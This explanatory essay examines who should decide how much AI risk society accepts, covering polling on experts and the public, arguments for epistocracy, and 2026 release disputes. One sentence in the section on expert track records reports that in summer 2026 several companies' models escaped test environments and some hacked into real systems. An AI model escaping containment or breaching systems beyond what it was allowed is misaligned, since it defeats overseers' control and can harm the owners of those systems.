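# Experts, Democracy and Legitimate Authority over AI Risk

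## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

The dispute is about who should decide how much risk from artificial intelligence a society takes on when specialists and the public disagree. Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether knowing more about a subject gives anyone the right to decide it for other people. AI has made the argument practical because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, warn that their own products could do enormous harm, and voters have begun to care. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a broad voter backlash against AI as one of the defining features of the US midterm elections of November 2026.

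### A release decision taken apart

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, which hackers could use to attack critical computer networks. Days after the launch, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the new models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. Two weeks later, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, the administration let the company offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

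Whether the administration was right to step in depends partly on facts: how likely hackers were to misuse the models, how much damage they could do, and how much defenders would gain from the same tools. The two sides seem to have disagreed about these facts. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and had received assurances that it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had justified the restriction with verbal evidence and that nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation.

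Even if people had agreed on the facts, they could still have disagreed about the value of a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay in AI development could be fatal for a patient in that position but could benefit a hospital that hackers might shut down.

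A small calculation separates these two questions. Let *p* be the probability that a release now leads to a disaster and *q* the probability after a delay. Let *H* stand for how bad the disaster would be and *D* for the cost of the delay, on a common scale. On a simple expected-value view, delay is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *D*.

Suppose one specialist thinks that waiting would cut the probability of disaster from 0.3 to 0.1 percent. Delay is then worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 500 times as bad as the delay. For a colleague who puts both probabilities ten times lower, the disaster would have to be more than 5,000 times as bad. Security researchers have evidence about *p* and *q*, and about the physical damage behind *H*, but their training does not cover how to weigh that damage against the patient's lost years.

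The calculation also does not settle who may act on it. It adds up gains and losses across different people, and those who profit from an early release may not be those who suffer if it goes wrong. Somebody could accept every number and still deny that a company, or the Commerce Department, has any right to impose the result on everyone else. The question of authority is whether they have that right. The June case shows that this question does not always set experts against the public. An elected administration overrode a company full of specialists, and critics complained that the administration had too little expertise. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, told Politico that the administration had not hired the experts such work needs and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reported.

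### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how bad a harm is. Risk acceptance means deciding which risks are worth bearing, who should bear them and for what benefit. Many arguments for expert rule are good only when applied to assessment. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) reports the French physicist Étienne Klein's point that scientific truth comes from testing, not popular agreement. If Klein is right, nobody should put *p* and *q* to a vote, but it does not follow that scientists should choose how much *H* or *D* matters.

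In practice the two activities are hard to separate. In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily held back new models. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that the company had paused their general release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, because they fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required. Anthropic both measured the classifiers' errors and chose the standard. Engineers can measure how many dangerous requests a classifier misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. But a stricter classifier usually stops more attackers and also blocks more honest security researchers, and measurement can't determine the right balance between the two.

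The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement. A provider whose "high-risk" system complies with the official technical standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. Industry and technical specialists dominate the bodies that write such standards, while citizens' groups take part unevenly and often lack resources. Unver concludes in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that experts largely decide what level of risk is acceptable, outside any democratic forum. These standards cover systems in regulated uses, not the release of frontier models as such. Still, it is worth watching for cases where a choice about whose interests count passes as a technical specification.

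### Legitimacy and the arguments for it

Legitimacy is a body's moral right to make binding decisions. Perceived legitimacy is people's actual acceptance of that body. The two can differ, because people may obey a body that has no such right or defy one that has it. Anthropic's compliance in June is not evidence of either, since a company may obey an order simply because the penalties are severe.

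To argue instrumentally is to judge a way of deciding by the quality of its results, and to argue procedurally is to judge it by its fairness, whatever its results. Someone who wants engineers to control releases because they would prevent more disasters is arguing instrumentally, and someone who wants a vote because everybody bears the risk is arguing procedurally. Defenders of democracy can use both kinds of argument. Epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is justified partly because it tends to reach correct decisions, is instrumental. Unver uses a related pair of terms from political science, "output legitimacy" for effective and acceptable outcomes and "input legitimacy" for participation and representation. He finds that AI governance tends to favor output legitimacy.

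Evidence that experts decide better would weaken an instrumental case for democracy but not a procedural one. Existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, does weaken the procedural case somewhat. Losing a vote is fair partly because the losers have a chance to win the next one, and there would be no next vote after an extinction. This is also an objection to letting experts decide, since a mistake of theirs would be just as final.

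Technocracy and epistocracy are easy to confuse because both give power to the knowledgeable. In a technocracy, specialists make the decisions in their field instead of elected politicians or voters. An epistocracy gives people more formal political power because they know more. A board of engineers with the final say over every model release would be technocratic. A law that gave a second vote to anyone who passed an exam in science and economics would be epistocratic, even though elected politicians would still make all the decisions.

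### Four powers an expert can hold

"Letting experts decide" covers at least four arrangements. In the weakest, experts advise and somebody else decides. Anthropic, for example, has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. This access can make their advice much better informed, but it does not by itself let them stop a release.

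Under delegation, experts make binding decisions within limits that an elected body sets and can change. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested such an arrangement, in which new legislation could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to determine when AI training should pause. Congress would define the center's task and could take it back.

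A veto is only a power to block. A panel with a veto over releases could not order a company to publish a model or to spend more on safety. The panel would also have a reason to be overcautious, because the public would see the harm from a model it wrongly approved, but nobody could identify the patients whom a wrongly blocked model would have saved.

Experts who rule choose the goals as well as the means, and no outside body can reverse them. Hardly anyone in the AI debate asks for this outright. The worry is more that experts' lesser powers will grow into rule, as when a minister no longer dares to contradict a scientific adviser, or when a legislature delegates "safety" without saying how much safety it wants. Ter-Minassian offers the COVID-19 lockdowns as a case of epidemiological expertise superseding public opinion. But in Britain and France, at least, ministers imposed the lockdowns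 after hearing from scientists, and voters could later remove the ministers, so the scientists' advice was very powerful but did not amount to a right to rule.

### Why "follow the experts" is ambiguous for AI

AI experts disagree about how to handle the risks, so anyone who wants governments to follow them has to say which ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, and that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that has been working on plans for slowing AI, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, Lifland thinks an international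 agreement is probably necessary, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the level of safety to which Anthropic hopes to draw its rivals "woefully inadequate".

Amodei and Lifland both want slower AI progress, and only some of their disagreement is technical. It is for computer scientists to judge how long it will take to align superintelligent AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the aims people intend for it. But a machine-learning researcher has no special standing on whether China would sign and keep an agreement.

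Many of the best-informed people work for the companies concerned. Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This financial interest does not necessarily mean that the company's leaders play the danger down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei, its chief executive, says that others have instead accused the company of hyping the danger or seeking regulatory capture, which means steering a regulator or adviser towards a special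 interest and away from the public interest. Outsiders can know that the company has an interest and still be unable to tell how it biases the advice. Governments cannot solve this problem by ignoring company staff, who know the newest models best. They are therefore in a state of epistemic dependence, which means that they rely on another party for knowledge they cannot obtain or check themselves.

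Finally, nobody can check the estimates against a record. Weather forecasters earn trust by being calibrated, which means that when they give a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. No AI catastrophe has happened, so no expert has a track record at predicting one. There have been smaller failures, as in the summer of 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments and some hacked into real systems. Incidents like these help in estimating how often controls fail, but how often such a failure would grow into a disaster is still a matter of theory.

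Amodei's view of risk makes the numbers even harder to use. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If so, any single figure for AI risk includes a guess about how well people will govern AI, and making a good guess requires more than machine-learning expertise.

### Who decides in December 2026

In the United States, a frontier model's developer formally decides whether to release it, under a safety policy the company writes for itself. On September 29 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A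 separate, voluntary framework lets the government examine the most advanced models before release. The executive order behind it expressly disclaims any mandatory license, and Just Security has argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. Congress has passed no federal licensing law, though bills are pending. The government may be exercising more control in practice than the law provides. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to choose who gets the newest models, though a White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. In the European Union, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models.

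### Four positions and what divides them

Four answers to the question of who should decide have serious defenders:

- People who know more should have more formal political power, through extra votes, for example, or a council of the informed that can block laws.
- Elected politicians should set the goals and the tolerable level of risk, and expert agencies that they can overrule should do the rest.
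- The public should decide which risks to accept, by voting or with the help of citizens' panels, groups of residents, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and recommend.
- When a danger moves faster than ordinary politics, a government should be able to act first under temporary emergency powers and answer for it afterwards.

The dispute between epistocrats and democrats depends largely on voters' competence, which in the mathematical theorems about voting means the probability that one person picks the better of two options. If large groups of ordinary voters judge technical risk well, the instrumental case for giving some people extra votes mostly fails. If they judge it badly, democrats must appeal to fairness or find ways to inform voters, and it matters whether governments heed citizens' panels and what happened when democracies overrode expert advice.

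The case for expert agencies depends less on voters than on the experts. It weakens if AI companies can capture the experts, or if an agency can learn only what developers choose to show it. Politicization, in which trust in an expert claim comes to depend on party or camp, would also weaken it. There are already signs of this. Basu describes Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, as a bogeyman of Trump's movement.

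The case for emergency authority depends on the claim that there is too little time for ordinary decision-making. Ter-Minassian lists the speed of AI development among the reasons for expert leadership, since democratic deliberation lags behind it. But acting quickly helps only if the people acting know enough to act well, and the hardest thing to guarantee in advance is that they will give the power back.

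## Where the public and AI experts disagree

Whether to follow experts or the public matters most where they disagree. They differ widely on whether AI will benefit people, but have similar views on whether government will regulate it enough.

### The same questions put to both groups

The most direct comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which the US polling organization Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. They answered between August 12 and 18, 2024, and their responses have a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points.

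Experts were harder to sample because nobody keeps a list of them. Pew Research Center listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, found email addresses for 7,933 who seemed to live in the United States, and invited them all. About 13 percent took part between August and October 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading research meeting in machine learning, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. The survey's "experts" may therefore build models, sell them or study their ethics.

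The predictions below concern the United States over the next 20 years.

| Share who said that | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than to harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
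| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| They worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| They have little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| They have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

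Some of these answers differ without contradicting each other. People answered the question about personal benefit for their own lives, so a machine-learning engineer who expects to gain and a cashier who expects to lose may both be right. The experts were also not more optimistic about everything. They were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, which is compatible with thinking that AI will improve work for people who still have it.

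Sex explains some, but not most, of the optimism gap between experts and the public. Among experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, so a sample with many men will show more optimism. Among the public, 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expected the same, which leaves a gap of 41 points between expert and public men and 24 points between expert and public women.

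A comparison with the British public shows much the same pattern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a June and July 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers who had published on AI with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers thought AI could do nothing positive for people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. But both groups had the same top three when picking likely harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

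This comparison is looser than Pew's, since the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year after the public. But researchers based in Britain did not differ much from the rest, so geography probably does not explain the gap.

### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

Pew surveyed the public in August 2024, more than two years ago, when only a third of US adults had ever used an AI chatbot, compared with 98 percent of the experts. The escapes of AI models from test environments came about two years later. Nobody appears to have repeated the matched comparison since, though pollsters have surveyed the public alone and found it still wary.

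The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, said he imagined self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. Most of Pew's experts would have thought his fear reasonable.

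Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The phrase "could potentially" sets a low bar for concern, and many of the 73 percent who expressed it may be only mildly worried.

Quinnipiac's question about regulation is more informative because it mentions a trade-off. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*,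 a poll published on September 18, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known figures on what AI researchers think about extinction come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent.

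Headlines usually give only this median of 5 percent, but the spread is at least as important. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, and that the mean was 16.2 percent, well above the median because a minority gave very high estimates. A researcher who puts the risk at zero has no reason to accept any delay to reduce it, while one who puts it at 70 percent should accept almost any delay that would help. A politician who is told only the median could therefore learn very little about what any individual expert would recommend.

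Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question and found far more agreement, with the middle 90 percent of the models giving answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published human opinions. If so, someone who asks a chatbot about AI risk may come to believe that human experts agree when they do not.

Researchers who take extinction seriously can still be hopeful on the whole. In the same survey, the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,704 people divided 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes of AI that surpasses human workers at every task. On average, they gave 23 percent to "extremely good" outcomes, 29 percent to "on balance good" ones, 18 percent to "on balance bad" ones, and 9 percent to "extremely bad" ones, such as human extinction. In another survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, 41 percent of AI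 scientists perceived both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

O'Donovan and colleagues doubt that extinction is most researchers' main worry. When they asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology whose harms come from how people deploy it.

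The result is good evidence of what respondents prioritize, but weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The team also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 percent, and some of those may also concern extinction. The public's priorities look similar in one respect. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so autonomously.

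### How wording and sampling change the answers

Some AI researchers object to the extinction question itself. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction and were unclear about what the imagined AI could do. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how unsure they are.

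AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey used four differently worded questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the median was 5 percent on three of them and 10 percent on the other. That answers the suspicion that one odd phrasing produced the result. But the question that drew 10 percent asked only about extinction through human inability to control AI, which cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two versions, and people tend to give round numbers, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. Still, estimates that double when the question gets narrower are rough impressions. They show that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but they are too unstable to use as the probability in a calculation about whether to release a model.

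The choice of respondents can affect the results even more than the wording of the question. Organizers of an event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and partly to changes in the question and the passage of more than two years.

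Surveys of experts have a milder form of the same problem. Most of the people whom Pew and O'Donovan's team invited did not reply, and nobody knows how they differ from those who did, so Pew says that its results represent only the experts who responded. Publishing a paper or speaking at a conference is also a rough test of expertise in catastrophic risk. A medical imaging specialist would qualify for these surveys, but an engineer who spends every day trying to break a frontier model's safeguards and never publishes would not.

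The main difficulty with the public is that many people have not thought much about AI. In 2024 a third of US adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9 percent of experts. People who are unsure may make up an answer on the spot and change it after hearing evidence, which is one reason for interest in citizens' panels. There is some sign that opinion has settled. In September 2026, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite a summer of alarming incidents.

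Polls also let people endorse goals that may conflict without choosing among them. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll could call human control, workers' jobs and economic growth all "extremely important." Even when Quinnipiac asked about slowing development, it did not specify how long the delay would be or what people would give up. People who support a month of testing might not support delaying new medicines by ten years.

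### Whom people trust to decide

Majorities of Pew's experts and of its public sample lacked confidence both in the government's ability to regulate AI and in companies to use it responsibly. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, asked "Who's supposed to do it then?" when she discussed the finding in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization.

Experts' distrust of AI companies varies with where they work. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private firms. The two groups were much closer in their doubts about government. It is hard to say whether industry experts know more about the companies' precautions or simply think better of their own industry.

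More recent polls also show public distrust. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted to do a better job on AI, 39 percent said neither. Labow reports that some others gave no preference and the rest split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

These findings measure trust, not people's views on who has the right to decide. Someone may expect Congress to regulate AI badly and still believe that only Congress has the right to do it. Quinnipiac's 86 percent is more relevant to that question, because requiring companies to meet independent standards means they can't be the sole judges of their own safety. But "independent" could mean that engineers, officials or a citizens' panel set the standards, and whoever sets them would decide how much risk is acceptable.

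### Which disagreements are about facts

Expert knowledge should count most where the two groups make different predictions. Whether trucks will drive themselves is partly an engineering question, so the experts' greater pessimism about drivers' jobs deserves attention. So does their optimism about productivity. Seventy-four percent of them thought AI was extremely or very likely to make humans more productive, compared with 17 percent of the public. But knowing how a model works isn't enough to predict who will get the extra income or whether a displaced driver will find other work, which are questions economists study. AI researchers seem unsure that the gains will be shared, since a large majority in O'Donovan's survey worried that some people would benefit more than others.

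Differences in values are harder to isolate, because words such as "positive" and "concerned" combine a prediction with a judgment about what matters. In 2024, 57 percent of the public and 37 percent of experts were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people. The public may have expected a greater loss, or it may have minded the same loss more. Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction also has good reason to tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. To find out whether the public is less willing to bear risk, pollsters would have to give both groups the same probabilities and ask how much delay they would accept.

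The public and AI experts hold similar views on several matters. In both groups, 55 percent were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions, and about one in ten expected AI to be good for elections. Both groups feared lax regulation more than excessive regulation. The widest known disagreement about extinction is among the researchers themselves.

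## The case for giving the knowledgeable more political power

Epistocrats argue that uninformed voters should have less influence because their mistakes harm everyone else. This argument seems to fit AI, since the subject is technical, many voters have thought little about it, and a bad law could harm people who had no say in it.

### Mill's extra votes and Brennan's juries

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and educated people to have more than one. He believed that taking part in politics educates people, which is a reason to include almost everyone, but he did not think everyone's judgment deserved equal weight. As Lucky (2019) points out in *Flawed Wisdom*, Mill also held that the educated must not have so many votes that they can overwhelm everybody else. In an electorate of 1,000 with 100 graduates, giving each graduate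 nine votes would let them tie the other 900 voters, who have one vote each, so Mill's limit would allow each graduate eight at most. The graduates would then need the support of more than 50 of the others to win.

Mill's argument is mostly about results. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) adds one about rights. He imagines one jury that ignores the trial and convicts, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts because the defendant is Muslim. Enforcing these verdicts would be unjust even if the defendant happened to be guilty. Brennan concludes that defendants have a right to a competent jury, and that people have the same right against anyone who makes momentous decisions and imposes them by force. He calls this the competence principle. A decision violates it if the people who made it were incompetent or morally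 unreasonable, or if competent people made it carelessly.

Brennan applies the principle to voters too, because they choose who governs, and governments can take away people's property, liberty and lives. A single vote almost never changes an election, so people have little reason to study the issues before voting. Brennan therefore thinks the state may have to screen out incompetent voters one by one. He sets aside the theorems according to which a large electorate can decide well even if most of its members know little.

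The jury analogy supports the principle better than it supports screening voters. A test measures what people know, and someone could pass it and then choose a candidate for having a nicer voice. By Brennan's own standard, that vote would still be unjust to everyone it affects. But he claims only that restricting the vote to competent people would be less unjust than universal suffrage, and he accepts that the best governments today are all democracies in which every adult can vote.

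### Designs for an epistocracy

The simplest design is to require voters to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates. Brennan compares it to a driving test and says that anyone willing to make the effort could qualify. He would let even a three-year-old vote if the child were knowledgeable enough. A government could instead give extra votes to those who pass, as Mill suggested. Lucky thinks that Brennan, unlike Mill, intends the informed to be able to outvote everyone else.

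According to Lucky, Brennan seems to prefer "government by simulated oracle", in which everyone votes and takes a knowledge test. Statisticians then estimate how the less informed would have voted if they had known more, and the government acts on the corrected result. This system does not itself give any group a larger say, but whoever writes the test and the statistical model has a great deal of power.

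A veto does not change anyone's vote. The public elects a legislature as before, and a council of knowledgeable people can strike down its laws but cannot write any.

Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, favors giving expert institutions binding power, each within its own field. She calls this "limited epistocracy", though it is closer to technocracy. For example, FEMA, the US disaster relief agency, has to wait for a president or governor to declare an emergency. Jeffrey imagines merging it with the National Weather Service, so that a finding by the forecasters would trigger its powers automatically. An AI version might suspend a model's release as soon as a laboratory of security engineers found that the model could break into power grids. To keep citizens included, Jeffrey would have such institutions offer several acceptable courses of action instead of a single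 command. The developer might then choose between waiting, restricting access and adding safeguards.

All of these designs depend on being run honestly. Brennan admits that a ruling party could use an exam to disenfranchise its opponents and that interest groups would fight to control it. He suggests trying exams in one relatively uncorrupt US state, such as New Hampshire, and extending them only if they work. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019), a response to Brennan's book *Against Democracy*, suggests that the biggest obstacle to epistocracy may be that nobody knows enough to make it work well.

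### Porter and Gibbons on existential risk

*Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (Porter and Gibbons, 2024) makes the most careful argument connecting these ideas to existential risk. Porter and Gibbons direct it at John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) makes equal political liberty, including one person, one vote, a requirement of justice. Rawls asks what principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance". These people, whom he calls the parties, know general facts about politics and psychology but not their own class, talents, religion or generation. Because they don't know their generation, they must choose principles that they would want earlier generations to have followed.

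Porter and Gibbons argue roughly as follows:

1. No generation would want earlier ones to have neglected existential risk, so the parties would care greatly about reducing it.
2. Voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism make democracies worse at handling such risks.
3. Some liberal but non-democratic systems might suffer less from these faults.
4. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimizes existential risk.
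5. The parties therefore have a significant reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

The first premise is hard to reject. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is about one in six. Even if his estimate is several times too high, people who might live in that century would want somebody to have worked on the problem, because nobody can enjoy any of Rawls's other liberties after an extinction.

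The second premise draws on three bodies of research. Voters know little about politics and have little incentive to reason well about what they do know, and in a partisan group they may lose friends by moderating their views. Short-termism comes partly from human psychology, which affects every kind of government, and partly from elections. Politicians seeking re-election do better by providing visible benefits now and leaving the burdens to people who can't yet vote. Many also depend on money from organizations that want quick results.

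The third premise claims only that a better system is possible. Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse shape, but a bettor who has not seen them has no reason to assume so. Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies outperform today's dictatorships, but they doubt that elections are the reason, since liberal institutions more broadly may be responsible. Nor are dictatorships the alternatives they have in mind. Any system they would permit must meet all of Rawls's other requirements, such as liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity.

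From this they derive what they call political experimentalism, the view that justice should permit societies to try some non-democratic systems and compare the results. They do not claim that epistocracy would reduce existential risk, or even that democracy would fail to minimize it. They also do not claim that the parties should reject democracy all things considered. They leave aside other arguments for democracy, including Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports citizens' self-respect, so someone could accept their reasoning and still conclude that democracy is required.

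AI only partly fits the argument. Porter and Gibbons say that most existential risks are remote, individually unlikely and complex, and they use misaligned AI as an example of complexity. They also list it among the risks whose status is disputed, though their argument doesn't depend on it, since nuclear war and engineered pandemics are enough to support it. But AI is not remote in the way an asteroid strike is, and voters have noticed it. Most Americans support independent safety standards even if they slow development, so it is hard to blame Congress's inaction on voters who ignore the future. Those voters may still be unable to tell a good standard from a bad one. The point about politicians' need for money seems more relevant, but campaign finance reform could address that without reducing anyone's right to vote.

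Experiments are also an awkward way to learn about catastrophes. Porter and Gibbons recognize that political systems can't be tested on an actual extinction, so they would judge them by how well they deal with complex, long-term problems in general. That could take decades, and an experiment with political power may be difficult to end. Porter and Gibbons also count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe. Taking the vote away from some people removes one of their protections against that outcome, even if the constitution still guarantees their other liberties. Lucky cites the political theorist Samuel Bagg, who thinks universal suffrage and competitive elections are worth keeping mainly because they protect people from elites who entrench themselves.

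### A veto council for AI law

A veto council is probably the easiest experiment to defend because everyone keeps an equal vote for the legislature. Porter and Gibbons note that Rawls himself accepts judicial review, which also lets a few people override a majority. But judges are supposed to apply a constitution, while Brennan's council could strike down a law simply because its members thought it unwise.

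If Congress set up such a council for AI, it would first have to decide what the members must know. An exam in machine learning would admit people who understand how models work but may know little about export controls or labor markets. An exam that covered everything relevant to AI policy would exclude nearly everyone. The choice of subjects would also influence the council's decisions, since economists and computer security specialists are likely to notice different drawbacks in the same bill.

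Somebody also has to choose the council's members. If the president appointed them, the council would probably come to resemble the party in power. Jeffrey suggests that professional communities could assess the qualifications of agency heads, but in AI, many of the best-placed assessors work for the companies that the laws would regulate. A more robust method might be to draw nine names by lot from everyone who passes the exam, limit them to a single term, and bar them from holding shares in AI companies. Whoever wrote the exam would still have considerable influence, and the ban on shares would keep out some of the people who know the newest models best.

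The council's usefulness would depend most on what it could block. It could stop a bill that banned all AI research because of a misunderstanding, or one that repealed safety testing after a year without accidents, but it could not make a legislature act. In the United States, the council would have no federal licensing law to protect and could only delay or prevent one. A veto favors existing rules, which currently leave most of the power with the companies.

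Congress could extend the veto to releases themselves, but the council would then be regulating companies rather than reviewing laws. A more modest version would let the council block a bill only by publishing a finding that the bill rested on a clear factual error, and would let Congress override the finding with a second vote. This would keep the council closer to assessing risks than to deciding which risks to accept, but it would also make the council little more than a very influential adviser.

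Vandamme (2019) opposes Brennan's council because it would increase the risk of bias and misrule, which equal inclusion and accountability to voters help limit, though very imperfectly. If legislators could override the council, voters could at least punish them for letting a bad veto stand, but without an override voters could not remove the people who had blocked their laws.

### Who made the experts boss?

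One way to resist all these designs would be to deny that anybody has political expertise. *Authority and Expertise* warns that this would mean giving up the idea that some political decisions are better than others or that some people are better at recognizing them. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher of democracy David Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a nutritionist may know what someone should eat and still have no right to force the diet on them.

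Brennan replies that he need not show that experts should be bosses, only that ignorant or unreasonable people should not have power over others, which he calls the anti-authority tenet. This reply works well for a voter exam, which takes power away from people who fail. It works less well for extra votes or a veto council, which give some people power that other competent citizens lack. Even a council that could only block decisions would need some positive claim to authority, because blocking a safety law exposes people to a risk that their representatives voted to reduce.

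Estlund also argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, roughly those of reasonable people. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about which ones. Brennan's example is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever, well-informed sister. She may be a competent voter, but she would fail a voter exam. An exam on AI would produce many such cases. For example, a nurse who could not explain how a neural network learns might still know better than its designers what happens when a hospital relies on one.

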